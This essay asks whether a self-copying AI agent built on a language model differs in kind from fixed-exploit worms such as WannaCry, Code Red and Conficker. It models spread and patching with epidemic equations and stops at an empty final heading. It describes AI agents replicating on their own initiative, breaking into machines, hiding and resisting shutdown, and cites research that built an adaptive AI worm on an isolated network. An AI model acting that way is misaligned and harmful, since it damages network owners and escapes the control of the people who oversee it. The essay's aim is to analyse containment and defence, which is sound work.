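# Does an adaptive AI agent differ in kind from a fixed-exploit computer worm?

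## What is being compared, and what would count as a difference in kind?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without a person's help. Worms have circulated since at least 1988, when the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet. A typical worm's author decided before release how it would get into other machines, and every copy used the same methods. An AI agent built on a large language model can instead inspect a machine its designer never saw, try one way in, and try another if that fails. It matters whether a self-copying agent would be a more troublesome worm or a different class of threat, because some people expect to contain an escaped agent based on what happened to earlier worms.

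### WannaCry and the basic terms

The worm WannaCry, which struck in May 2017, illustrates nearly all the vocabulary. A host is any machine on a network that a worm could infect. To enter a host, WannaCry needed a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets an outsider do something that should be forbidden. This flaw was in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. An exploit is the working code or steps that use a vulnerability to gain access. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) treats finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it as distinct tasks that call for different skills. WannaCry's makers didn't have to do either, because the US National Security Agency had developed the exploit, EternalBlue, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked it.

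While only the agency knew of the flaw, it was an unknown vulnerability, or zero-day. No patch existed because the software's maintainers did not know they needed one. A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability from the machines on which it is installed. Microsoft (2017) released the patch on 14 March and first detected WannaCry on 12 May, 59 days later. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-012* (2017) dates the leak of the exploit to 14 April. By the time of the outbreak, WannaCry was therefore using a published vulnerability, meaning one that is publicly known and usually has a patch but remains open on many machines.

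Each infected machine searched for unpatched Windows machines on its local network and, at the same time, at randomly generated internet addresses. The worm could spread without anyone clicking on anything. Once inside, it encrypted the owner's files, demanded $300 in bitcoin, and started searching again from the new host. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reported that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England, the worm locked 34 hospital trusts out of devices, and 46 more reported disruption without infection, some because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. The health service estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments.

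A kill switch and a software patch each limited the damage from WannaCry, though accounts often conflate the two. Before doing anything else, each copy of the worm tried to reach a particular web address and stopped if it got a response. A security researcher activated this kill switch on the first day by registering the address. Halstead and Righetti, who call the switch accidental, say it halted the attack after seven hours. The patch determined which machines the worm could enter. The National Audit Office found that every health service organisation WannaCry infected had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, although the service's IT body had sent out critical alerts in March and April. Some owners had no patch to install because Microsoft had not yet issued one for Windows XP, Windows 8 or Windows Server 2003. However, most of the infected health service devices ran Windows 7,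 for which a patch was already available.

A fixed-exploit worm is a worm whose author chose all of its routes before release. A route is any way into a machine, whether a software vulnerability, a misconfiguration, or a stolen or guessed password. WannaCry is a clear example, and an unusually simple one because it relied on a single software flaw.

### What an adaptive agent is

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when someone adds a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps. *AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024) describes a loop in which the model produces a structured request, the harness runs the matching tool, and the result goes back to the model, which can use it in the next request. If the tools include a network connection and a command line, the agent can list the services that a machine runs, try to enter through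 one of them, read the error message and revise the attempt. In this comparison, an adaptive agent is a language model that uses tools, works out at run time how to enter each target, and revises its approach after failure.

An agent of this kind needs far more computing resources than WannaCry, which took up less than four megabytes and ran on whatever machine it landed on. A capable language model is vastly larger and usually needs a specialised processor, so a self-copying agent must either bring its model along or stay connected to a copy elsewhere. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), built a worm that did both on an isolated test network. It installed its model on captured machines with suitable processors, and copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their queries to those machines. The model was open-weight, meaning that anyone can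 download its trained parameters and run it without its maker's servers, so no company could cut the worm off by closing an account.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate (2026)* distinguishes two ways self-replication might begin: a person releases an AI worm on purpose, or an agent starts copying itself on its own initiative. The comparison with WannaCry applies equally to both because it concerns how copies get into machines, not who or what launched the first one. The comparison applies much less to an agent that earns money and rents servers, another scenario in discussions of AI replication. Such an agent does not need to break into anything, so the history of patching has little bearing on it.

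### The argument from precedent

Rohlf, who rejects catastrophic accounts of AI, offers internet worms as "prior art" for AI systems that replicate themselves. The argument that people draw from this record is seldom written out in full. It can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Self-copying software has escaped onto the internet before.
2. Each worm relied on a finite set of routes into machines, which its author had chosen in advance.
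3. Closing those routes ended the worm's spread.
4. Therefore, defenders would also contain an AI agent that escaped.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that an agent would share whatever made the worms containable. Rohlf's own argument is broader than the numbered version. He attributes the decline of internet-wide worms to faster patching, but also to built-in protections that make flaws harder to exploit, better detection, organised efforts to cut off worms in real time, and a less uniform internet. He adds that attackers came to prefer stealth, and that good exploits became too valuable in espionage and crime to use on a worm that would be quickly noticed. Most of these causes do not depend on a worm having a fixed list of routes, so they might also constrain an agent without one. Another of his supporting claims is weaker now. In October 2024 he could say that no existing model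 was good enough at exploiting flaws to replicate by breaking into other machines, but Halstead and Righetti report that exploit development improved dramatically during 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos.

Other writers see the same history as a reason for alarm. *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI* quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on the idea that people could just switch off a dangerous AI. He challenges those who suggest it to switch off a computer virus. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* likewise warns that "there is no single off switch" once an agent has left its original infrastructure and begun to replicate.

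WannaCry supports both readings, because a worm can stop in two senses. The outbreak was over quickly, with new infections slowing to a trickle within four days, but nobody ever switched the software off. A version without the kill switch turned up within days, and in August 2018 a variant reached some 10,000 machines at the chipmaker TSMC and forced several factories to shut down for a time. The argument from precedent depends only on the weaker sense, in which the reproduction number (the average number of further machines that one infected machine infects before it is cleaned) falls below 1 and the outbreak dies out, even if stray copies linger. Yampolskiy's challenge concerns the stronger sense, in which the software itself is switched off, and defenders could fail it while still keeping an outbreak small.

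### The objection from adaptation

Guan and colleagues dispute the second premise. They write that every earlier worm shipped with a fixed set of vulnerabilities to exploit, and that patching those vulnerabilities has so far been enough to interrupt its spread. An agent that composes an attack for each target has no fixed set, so patching one vulnerability leaves open other strategies it might attempt.

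Guan and colleagues distinguish an adaptive agent from a fixed-exploit worm by when its attack routes are determined. A fixed-exploit worm's list of exploits exists before the first infection, so an analyst who captures one copy can, at least in principle, read off every route that all the other copies will ever use. An analyst who captures one copy of an adaptive agent gets a model and a harness, which may not contain the routes that another copy will find next week. Scientific American reports a researcher named Lie as saying that AI-powered worms are especially dangerous because they do not attack a single weakness. That alone would not make them different in kind, because a conventional worm can also carry several exploits, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge.

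The objection does not show that an agent has endless ways into a machine, or that defenders would fail to contain it. Any particular machine has a limited number of ways in at any given moment, even if nobody has a complete list of them, but defenders may not know which to close first. If premise 2 fails for agents, the record of patching no longer shows that defenders would contain one, but they might still do so by other means.

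The answer also depends on how much adaptation one has in mind. According to the forum post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, early replicators with incomplete adaptation could probably be stopped, but fully adaptive ones would resemble an endemic virus and be past a point of no return. The post's "full adaptation" includes hiding successfully and resisting shutdown, which is much more than finding a second way into a server. The post offers an intuition about these two extremes but no evidence of where between them the change would occur.

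### A ladder of adaptation

The word "adaptive" covers at least six abilities, and some of them are much older than language models. The table orders them by how far each lets a program depart from the plan its author fixed before release.

| Ability | What the program settles after release | Does it add a route that the author did not choose? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Which machines to try | No |
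| Choosing from a stored list of exploits | Which of the author's exploits suits this machine | No |
| Changing the form of its code | How to look different from earlier copies | No |
| Turning a published vulnerability into an exploit | How to use a flaw that someone else has disclosed | Yes, but a patch usually exists |
| Finding an unknown vulnerability | Where a flaw lies that the maintainers have missed | Yes, and no patch exists yet |
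| Switching to another kind of route | Whether a password, a misconfiguration or a deceived person offers a way in | Yes, and often no software patch would close it |

WannaCry was at the bottom of the ladder. It picked internet addresses at random and had one exploit to try on them. Other malware has gone further. Halstead and Righetti give Conficker as an example of a worm that changed its code after release. Such changes can get a worm past a scanner that looks for a known pattern, but they don't help it get into a machine whose owner has patched the vulnerability it exploits. Premise 2 still holds for a worm with the first three abilities. Any of the other three would make it false, at least as a claim about routes chosen in advance.

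An agent that writes exploits from public advisories has to reach machines before their owners install the patches. Guan and colleagues' worm showed a form of this ability when it exploited three flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended. An agent that finds unknown vulnerabilities can attack before a patch exists, though Rohlf doubts that it could find them in remote machines. He argues that attackers seldom have the access needed to study a remote system closely, and that this is a large part of why human attackers so often fall back on phishing (tricking people into letting them in). His argument is weaker when the target runs software that an attacker can obtain and study elsewhere, as EternalBlue's target did.

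Switching routes comes last in the table because it departs furthest from a list of software flaws. Its position doesn't indicate difficulty, since trying a reused password may take far less skill than finding a new flaw. Deception isn't new either. Many early worms travelled by email and needed the recipient to open an attachment. The people who wrote those worms chose that route in advance, whereas an adaptive agent would turn to it because something else had failed.

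### Three tests of "in kind"

Guan and colleagues call their worm a fundamentally new class of threat. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* is milder, describing AI as extending what a worm can already do inside a target environment. Both descriptions can be true, because a program can work in a new way and still have familiar effects. Three separate tests distinguish these possibilities.

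The test of mechanism concerns how a program gets in. An agent differs in kind from a fixed-exploit worm on this test if it works out ways into machines after release, using a process the worm lacks. Doing what the worm does faster, or with a longer list of exploits, would be a difference of degree. Passing this test is weak evidence that an agent is more dangerous. If an agent reasoned afresh about every machine but always arrived at the flaw WannaCry used, its mechanism would be new, and the March 2017 patch would stop it just as well as it stops WannaCry.

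The test of population behaviour concerns the outbreak as a whole, not what happens inside any one copy. Suppose defenders identify the route behind most infections and patch it on nearly every machine. If the reproduction number then drops below 1 and stays there, the agent behaves like a worm. If copies shift to other routes and the number stays above 1, or soon climbs back, the outbreak no longer depends on any one flaw. An outbreak that dies out after the patch, but more slowly than WannaCry would have, is not different in kind. The mechanism alone does not determine the outcome, which also depends on how many machines have a second way in and how quickly the agent finds it, among other quantities. A simple model of spread can relate these quantities.

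The test of defence is the most useful one for people who run networks. By this test, an agent differs in kind if the measures that suffice against fixed-exploit worms would fail against it. The comparison has to include everything that worked against worms, not only patching. The National Audit Office noted that managing their internet-facing firewalls would have protected organisations against WannaCry whether or not they had patched. If the same sort of barrier also held against an adaptive agent, defenders might need to rely on it far more heavily, but they would not need a new kind of defence. The comparison should leave out WannaCry's kill switch, which worked because the worm's makers had left it in the code. Defenders cannot plan on the next author doing the same.

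## Why does patching stop a worm, and when would it fail?

Patching protects a network much as vaccination protects a population. Each patched machine is one fewer for the worm to infect, and if enough owners install the patch, the worm loses infected machines faster than it gains them. How many owners must do so depends on the worm's reproduction number, which researchers learned to calculate for computers by adapting models of infectious disease.

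### The epidemic model

A group at IBM began building such models in 1991, when computer viruses travelled mostly on floppy disks. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) summarises the approach. Each day, an infected machine has some probability of passing the virus to another machine (the birth rate) and some probability that its owner will find and remove it (the death rate). If the birth rate exceeds the death rate, the virus can become widespread, though it may still die out by chance while only a few machines carry it. If the birth rate is lower, the virus always dies out. In a simulation of 100 machines, a virus with a birth rate five times its death rate spread until the number of infected machines levelled off, and it persisted at that level. Another, with a birth rate 10% below its death rate, reached a few machines and died out. The two rates are equal at the epidemic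 threshold, where the reproduction number is 1. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) reports that many known viruses were below the threshold, which helps explain why so few of them turned up in real incidents.

Worms that scan the whole internet can run out of machines to infect within hours, so a model of them has to count the machines that remain. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, built such a model for Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. They assumed that each infected machine chooses its targets at random and, at the start of the outbreak, finds and infects K vulnerable machines per hour. As the worm spreads, more of the machines it finds already have it. If i is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, then

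di/dt = K × i × (1 − i)

The infected share grows exponentially at first, slows as uninfected machines become scarce, and levels off near 100%. K depends on how quickly an infected machine tries new addresses and how many of those addresses belong to vulnerable machines, so halving the number of vulnerable machines halves K. In this model, nobody cleans infected machines, so patching can slow the worm and leave it fewer victims but can't stop it.

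Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, put cleaning back in. They started from the Kermack-McKendrick model, a standard description of epidemics in which individuals recover and become immune. Let S be the number of uninfected machines that are open to attack and I the number of infected machines. Each infected machine infects βS others per hour, while owners clean a fraction γ of the infected machines per hour. Therefore

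dI/dt = βSI − γI = (βS − γ) × I

An infected machine stays infected for 1/γ hours on average and infects βS others per hour, so the reproduction number, R, is βS/γ. The number of infected machines grows only while R is above 1, which means S must be larger than γ/β. If S is already below that level when the worm arrives, there is no epidemic.

It helps to separate the effect of patching from everything else. If N is the number of all the machines that a worm might attack, open or not, then

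R = (βN/γ) × (S/N) = a × s

An outbreak shrinks if s is less than 1/a, where s is the share of machines that are open to attack and a is the number of machines that one infected machine attacks competently before someone cleans it. An attack is competent if it would succeed on a machine with an open route. Patching lowers s. Finding and cleaning infected machines sooner lowers a, and so does slowing or blocking their attacks.

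### Code Red as a test of the model

Code Red relied on a single flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server software. The security firm eEye published the flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the worm appeared in mid-July but hardly spread, because a bug in its random number generator made every infected machine try the same sequence of addresses. Most attempts hit machines that were already infected or that the worm could not enter. In the model, s was high but a was tiny.

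A corrected version began to spread on 19 July. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, reports that the worm infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, with over 2,000 new infections per minute at the peak. It stopped spreading at midnight UTC because its author had programmed it to.

The model without cleaning describes the first half of that day well. Staniford and colleagues estimated K at about 1.8 machines per hour, so infections doubled roughly every 23 minutes. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) also reports exponential growth from 11:00 to 16:30 UTC. But from about 20:00 the number of attempted infections fell hour by hour, which cannot happen if infected machines stay infected forever, as the model assumes.

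Zou and colleagues explained the fall by adding two factors. People cleaned infected machines and patched healthy ones, and did so faster as news of the worm spread. The worm's traffic also overloaded some routers, which slowed it down. In their model, Code Red had infected about 60% of the vulnerable servers that were online at 19:00 UTC, whereas Staniford and colleagues had concluded that it had reached almost all of them. The newer model follows the data more closely, but Zou and colleagues chose its parameters to fit the data, and a model with more parameters can usually fit better. If their values are right, R was 16 at the start, and owners would have had to patch about 94% of the vulnerable servers beforehand to bring it down to 1.

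They fell far short of that. The worm survived on some infected machines with inaccurate clocks until 1 August, when its code allowed it to spread everywhere again. Its return was an unusually clean experiment, because the worm was the same and the main change was in the number of vulnerable machines. That day, Staniford (2001) estimated in *CRv2 August 1st dynamics* that K had fallen to about 0.7, and inferred that a little less than half as many machines were vulnerable as in July. Moore and colleagues, who had been checking 10,000 of the machines infected in July each day, found a smaller improvement, with only 32% patched before the worm returned. These results may be compatible, since owners who disconnected a server or blocked the worm at a firewall would also have slowed it without installing the patch.

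On either estimate, patching had slowed Code Red without stopping it. The worm infected about 275,000 machines on the first day of its return. If R had been 16 in July, the drop in K would have reduced R to about 6. Although the worm's return had been predicted in the news for days, the patched share doubled to 64% only after the second outbreak had begun.

Code Red therefore supports the model but weakens the third premise of the argument from precedent, that closing a worm's routes ended its spread. The worm's built-in timer ended the July outbreak. Patching a large share of machines was not enough to stop a worm this contagious, even though it had only one route.

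### One route and ten

Suppose an infected machine competently attacks 20 others before someone cleans it, and the worm's only route is open on 20% of machines. R is then 20 × 0.20 = 4. If owners patch until the route is open on 2% of machines, R falls to 0.4 and the outbreak dies out.

Now suppose that an adaptive agent has ten routes, each open on only 2% of machines, and that whether one route is open doesn't affect whether another is. A machine is safe only if all ten are closed, which has a probability of 0.98^10, or 81.7%. The other 18.3% of machines are open to attack.

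| Illustrative case | a | s | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| One route, before patching | 20 | 20% | 4.0 |
| One route, after patching | 20 | 2% | 0.4 |
| Ten routes, each open on 2% of machines | 20 | 18.3% | 3.7 |
| The same after defenders close one route | 20 | 16.6% | 3.3 |
| Ten routes, but a slower agent | 5 | 18.3% | 0.9 |

A network with ten well-patched routes is almost as exposed as one with a single unpatched route. Closing one of the ten barely helps, and defenders would have to close eight to bring R below 1. The objection from adaptation is correct in this case, because a response that stops a one-route worm has little effect on the agent.

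An agent with ten routes can still die out, as in the last row of the table, where it attacks only five machines before someone cleans the one it is on. Adaptation could make an agent slow. Each machine infected with Code Red sent about 11 probes per second, all looking for the same flaw, whereas an adaptive agent has to spend time and computing power studying each target. In the example, having ten routes instead of one makes s about nine times as large, so the agent is more contagious than a one-route worm with the same 2% exposure unless adapting to its targets reduces a by a factor of more than nine.

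A slow agent doesn't necessarily have a low a, because a also depends on how long each infection lasts. An agent that attacks a quarter as many machines per day but goes unnoticed for four times as long has the same R. A slower outbreak would give owners more time to patch, but it may also provoke less patching because they would have less reason to hurry. Zou and colleagues assume that people patch faster as infections accumulate, and the response to Code Red's return fits that assumption.

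### New routes and the time they stay open

In the example so far, the agent's list of routes is fixed. An agent that can use newly published vulnerabilities, or find unknown ones, keeps adding to its list while defenders remove entries. In the long run, the average number of open routes equals the rate at which new ones appear times the average time each stays open.

With a = 20 and each route open on 2% of machines, two open routes give an R of 0.8 and three give 1.2, so R reaches 1 at about two and a half routes. If four new routes appear each month, the average number open stays below that threshold only if defenders close each one within about 19 days. If eight appear each month, they have less than ten days. For the slower agent with a = 5, the threshold is about 11 routes, so at four new routes a month defenders have about 12 weeks. Measures that lower a therefore give defenders more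 time to patch, as well as reducing R directly.

The two kinds of program could differ as populations on this condition. A fixed-exploit worm gains no new routes, so defenders who keep closing its existing ones will eventually bring R below 1 however slowly they work, although the worm may do most of its damage first. If an agent keeps finding new routes, slow patching can leave R above 1 indefinitely. A conventional worm can also gain routes if its author keeps sending it new exploits, so the difference is not strictly between AI and other software.

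The time limit is harder to meet because it covers the whole period from when the agent can first use a route until enough owners have installed the patch. For an unknown vulnerability, that period begins before the software's maintainers have started work on a patch. On the other hand, the rate of new routes should include only those that the agent can find and use successfully, which may exclude most published flaws. The number of open routes would also vary around its average, so an outbreak could grow for a few weeks even when the average was low enough for it to shrink over a year.

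### Neglected machines and uneven networks

The 18.3% figure holds only if routes are scattered independently across machines, and they probably aren't. An owner who has missed one patch has often missed others, and the same machine may also have a weak password. Sensors at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory recorded attacks from machines infected with Code Red, Code Red II (a separate worm that used the same flaw) and Nimda, which spread in several ways. Staniford and colleagues report that about 20,000 of those machines had two of the worms and 1,000 had all three. This suggests that the routes aren't independent, but it isn't a clean test, because two of the worms shared a flaw and Nimda could enter through a backdoor that Code Red II left behind.

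Clustering can reduce the agent's R from above 1 to below 1. Suppose 5% of machines are neglected, and each of the ten routes is open on 40% of those machines and on no others. Each route is still open on 2% of all machines, but the agent can now enter at most the neglected 5%. With a = 20, its R is 0.99, whereas assuming independence would give 3.7, almost four times as high.

Clustering also makes patching one flaw at a time even less useful. In this version, closing one route leaves R at 0.99, and closing five of the ten only reduces it to 0.92, because most neglected machines still have another way in. Repairing or disconnecting half of the neglected machines would cut R to 0.50. Defenders facing an agent with many routes may therefore gain more by finding neglected machines than by rushing out the next patch.

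The model also depends on even mixing, meaning that any infected machine can reach any other equally easily. Firewalls and separate networks prevent that. White and colleagues showed that when contacts are mostly local, a virus can spread very slowly, sometimes roughly linearly rather than exponentially. But inside one organisation, machines often run the same software and trust each other. Code Red II favoured addresses near the infected machine, so it could spread rapidly through an internal network once past the outer firewall. An agent could have an R below 1 across the internet and well above 1 inside a hospital or company.

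Hubs, machines with unusually many connections, also make averages misleading. *Threshold Conditions for Arbitrary Cascade Models on Arbitrary Networks* criticises the early IBM model for assuming that all machines have equal contact with one another, which is not true of real networks. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulie (2006), in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, replace the average number of connections with the spectral radius, a number calculated from the full map of connections between machines. They show that a small initial infection stays small if the cleaning rate divided by the infection rate along each connection is larger than the spectral radius.

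In a network where every machine has the same number of connections, the spectral radius equals that number, so using the average gives the same result. The two differ when one central server is connected to 100 machines that have no other connections. The average machine then has about two connections, but the spectral radius is 10. Based on the average, cleaning would seem to need to be only about twice as fast as infection along each connection, but the guarantee requires it to be ten times as fast. The outbreak might still die out with slower cleaning, but defenders could not count on it. A server with administrator access to every machine in a company is this kind of hub, and an agent that tries stolen passwords as well as software flaws would have more ways to exploit it.

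Researchers have disagreed about whether a machine can be infected again after someone cleans it. White and colleagues assumed that it becomes vulnerable again, while Zou and colleagues objected that a patched machine is usually immune to the worm that infected it. Both could be true of Code Red, because restarting a server removed the worm from its memory but left the server open to reinfection until its owner installed the patch. An agent with ten routes into a machine fits the older assumption better. Closing the route it used leaves the other nine, so the agent can infect the same machine again. Such an outbreak settles at a level where new infections balance cleaning, as the virus did in the IBM simulation, rather than dying out as it runs out of vulnerable machines.

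### What "dying out" means

Even when R is below 1, each new introduction of a worm can infect a few machines before it dies out. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi's *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* models a worm's spread as a branching process, in which each infected machine infects a random number of others. One introduction then leads to 1/(1 − R) infections on average, counting the first. That is fewer than two machines when R is 0.4, but about 12 for the slow agent in the table. If someone keeps releasing new copies, or infected laptops keep rejoining the network, there will always be some infected machines.

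Real infections have lingered in this way. Staniford and colleagues found that Code Red kept coming back every month after August 2001, stronger each time, for reasons they could not explain. Brain, one of the first viruses for IBM-compatible PCs, was circulating by 1987 and spread through the floppy disks people used to start their computers. It declined without every infected disk having to be found, because it lost most of its chances to spread once computers started from hard disks. Even so, the organisations IBM monitored encountered it once more in early 1992, and White and colleagues wrote in 1995 that people still saw it on rare occasions.

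For a fixed-exploit worm, such remnants are usually a nuisance. They can cause a new outbreak only if enough vulnerable machines appear again, for instance because someone connects a batch of old, unpatched computers. An adaptive agent's remnants would be more troublesome because they could start spreading again whenever they gained enough new routes to push R back above 1.

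## How fixed were earlier worms and viruses?

The second premise of the argument from precedent is that a worm's author chose all its routes in advance. This fits Code Red exactly but many other worms less well. Some had several kinds of routes, some gained new ones after release, and some viruses rewrote their own code each time they copied themselves. The important question in each case is whether the program or a person supplied the change.

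### Worms with several routes

The Morris worm already combined software flaws with weak passwords and misplaced trust between machines. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, worked out its design from decompiled copies. The worm tried three routes in a fixed order until one worked: a service that let trusted machines run commands on one another, a flaw in a program that gave out information about users, and a debugging option that many administrators had left on in their mail software.

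The worm also guessed passwords on the machines it had infected. It tried variations on each user's name, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the machine's dictionary file. When a guess was right, the worm looked for the same person's accounts on other machines and tried the password there. Its author could not have known which passwords it would find, so someone who captured a copy could learn its method but not every password it would go on to use. This is a small exception to the idea that one copy of a fixed-exploit worm reveals all its routes. The method never changed, however. The attack on the user-information program worked only on VAX computers because the author had not written a version for the Sun machines that the worm also targeted, and the worm could not create one itself.

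Defenders could deal with a fixed program like the Morris worm by studying it. The worm began to spread at about 6 p.m. on 2 November 1988. By 5 a.m. a group at Berkeley had worked out interim steps to halt it, and by about 7 p.m. that evening the group had posted patches for all the software flaws the worm used. Some sites were slow to get the advice because they had disconnected from the internet to protect themselves. The patches did not fix weak passwords. Spafford recommended hiding the file of encrypted passwords, which any user could read at the time, and raising an alarm after repeated guesses.

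Nimda, which appeared in September 2001, had a wider range of routes. CERT/CC's *Nimda Worm* (2001), an advisory from the security response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists five:

- email from one user's machine to another's
- shared folders that their owners had left open
- infected websites, which passed the worm to visitors
- known flaws in Microsoft's web server software
- back doors that Code Red II and another worm had left behind

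Patches could close only some of these routes, because anyone who ran the email attachment infected their own machine even if its software was up to date. CERT/CC therefore recommended antivirus software and firewall rules for incoming and outgoing traffic as well as patches, and advised users to turn off JavaScript in their browsers until they had installed the patches. Nimda was an example of the many-route problem, but its routes were few enough for defenders to list within days. In eWeek's *Latest Worm Nimda Spreads Via Many Paths*, the CERT/CC analyst Roman Danyliw said that Nimda was "certainly not the first worm" to exploit several weaknesses.

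Stuxnet also exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes its aim as reprogramming industrial control systems and hiding the changes from the equipment's operators. It exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched, two to spread and two to gain more control of a machine once inside. It could also spread through network shares, a default password in industrial software, and an older Windows flaw that Conficker had already exploited. The earliest known version had none of these routes and travelled only in project files for the industrial software. People added the other routes in later versions. The unknown vulnerabilities were discovered before the worm was released.

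### Worms whose makers kept working on them

Conficker changed a great deal because its creators kept revising it. The first version appeared on 20 November 2008 and spread only through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. The second version, Conficker B, added two methods that the patch did not block. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran, in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, found that it tried over 240 common passwords on shared folders and copied itself onto USB drives, where it posed as the option to open the drive and view its files.

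Porras and colleagues suspect that the new routes explain much of Conficker B's success. In early February 2009 they estimated that Conficker B was active at under 3 million internet addresses and the original at under 1 million. This comparison is only suggestive, because Conficker B also shut down antivirus programs, which would have helped it survive on machines it had entered by the old route.

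Conficker's writers could also send new code to machines that were already infected. Every day, each copy generated the same list of 250 web addresses and checked them for an update, so the writers needed to register only one. A coalition of defenders worked out the lists for the first two versions and blocked the registrations. Porras and colleagues' *Conficker C Analysis* (2009) describes a third version, which infected machines began to receive in early March 2009. It drew on 50,000 addresses a day, spread over the registries of 110 internet domains, and could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another. As little as 15% of Conficker B's code survived unchanged. The worm's writers had also corrected a bug in a new cryptographic algorithm, using a fix that its inventor's group had recently released.

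People made this adaptation to a particular defence. It did not itself give Conficker a new way into uninfected machines, but it protected the channel through which the worm's creators could have sent one. It also made infections harder to end, because Conficker C turned off Windows updates and kept closing any of 23 security and diagnostic programs.

People who had not written the original Mirai did much of the work of adapting it. From August 2016 it infected cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying 62 default logins. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues call it worm-like because infected devices searched for others to infect, but a separate program on the operator's side installed the malware. After the source code appeared on a hacking forum on 30 September, rival operators made their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues collected 1,028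 samples and found 48 different lists of logins in them. They also found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure.

One of these variants is a rough test of what happens when a worm gains a route and then loses it. On 26 November 2016 it began to exploit a flaw in the remote management of home routers. Mirai's population, which had fluctuated between 200,000 and 300,000 devices, briefly reached 600,000. Deutsche Telekom soon patched its customers' routers, and the number fell back. Antonakakis and colleagues think the patch best explains the fall, and note that Mirai was again concentrated in the South American and South-East Asian networks where it had been before. The patch removed the infections the new route had added, but Mirai could still infect devices with default passwords. It later shrank to about 100,000 devices, apparently because some network operators intervened.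 Telefónica Colombia had hosted the most infected devices of any network, and their number fell by 98.5%.

Operators are still adding new ways for Mirai to infect devices a decade later. Cybersecurity Help's *Mirai botnet variant exploits Four-Faith industrial router Flaw for DDoS attacks* relays a report of a variant that from November 2024 used a previously unknown vulnerability in industrial routers and more than 20 known ones in other devices. In January 2026 Akamai detected a campaign that spread another variant through two recent vulnerabilities, one in n8n, a tool businesses use to automate office tasks. Warminsky, in *New Mirai variant adds stealth capabilities to notorious botnet code*, describes another descendant, Evooo1Bot, which enters through unpatched flaws in devices from at least six manufacturers. ThaiCERT's *Hundreds of Mirai Variants Drive 24% Surge in Botnet Activity*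 (2026) puts the number of variants in the hundreds.

Because people make these changes, the police can sometimes interrupt them. Warminsky reports that American, Canadian and German agencies acted against two Mirai descendants in March 2026, and that a Canadian man faced charges in May for running one of them. Arrests have not ended Mirai, because anyone can use its published code. Arrests would do even less against an agent that used captured machines to work out new ways to spread and needed nobody to maintain it.

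### Changing form without gaining a route

Viruses could change the form of their code without human help long before language models existed. Antivirus programs traditionally look for a signature, a sequence of bytes that appears in known copies of a virus. Virus writers responded with three increasingly thorough disguises.

An encrypted virus, such as Cascade in the late 1980s, scrambles most of its code with a key that can differ from copy to copy. It has to decrypt itself before it can run, so it carries a short, unencrypted decryption routine that a scanner can look for. A polymorphic virus, such as 1260 in 1990, varies the decryption routine as well. Scanners can still catch it by running it in a simulated computer until it has decrypted itself, because the code underneath is the same every time. A metamorphic virus, such as Simile in 2002, rewrites its whole body by reordering instructions,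 replacing some with equivalents and adding others that have no effect. Even the decrypted code then varies, so defenders have to rely more on what the program does than on what it looks like.

Worms also disguised themselves. The Morris worm masked its text so that a simple search of the file would reveal nothing. Conficker varied the data it sent in its attacks, even between attempts from the same machine. Porras and colleagues found that antivirus tools were unusually bad at recognising its versions.

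A disguise doesn't open any new machines to attack, so in the epidemic model it leaves s, the share of machines open to attack, unchanged. It can raise a, the number of machines that each infected one attacks, because an unnoticed infection lasts longer. The one-route worm in the earlier example had an R of 0.4 after patching, so a disguise would have to make infections last two and a half times as long to bring R back to 1. On a fully patched network, Conficker B's password list therefore mattered more than any of its concealment methods.

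### What Cohen's theorem rules out

Self-changing code is sometimes linked to Fred Cohen's proof that no program can correctly identify every virus. Cohen introduced the formal study of computer viruses in 1984, and his definition of a virus, which Spafford quotes, allowed for self-changing code from the start. It covers a program that infects others with "a possibly evolved copy of itself".

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose someone has written a perfect detector, which correctly reports whether any given program is a virus. A virus writer could then build a program that contains the detector and runs it on the program's own code. The program does nothing if the detector reports a virus, and infects other programs if the detector reports that it is harmless. Either report is wrong, so the perfect detector cannot exist. Alan Turing used similar reasoning to prove that no general method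 can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running.

The theorem rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program. A detector that recognises exact copies of one known virus is easy to write. A detector that never misses a virus is also easy to write if its users accept false alarms. In the extreme case, it blocks every program that nobody has approved. A detector may also catch nearly every virus in circulation while being wrong about contrived programs that no attacker would bother to write.

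The theorem also does not distinguish an adaptive agent from older malware. It applied to the viruses of the 1980s, and defenders contained many of those. It concerns recognising a program by inspecting it, whereas a patch keeps out any program that relies on the flaw it fixes, whether or not defenders recognise the program.

### Malware that calls a language model

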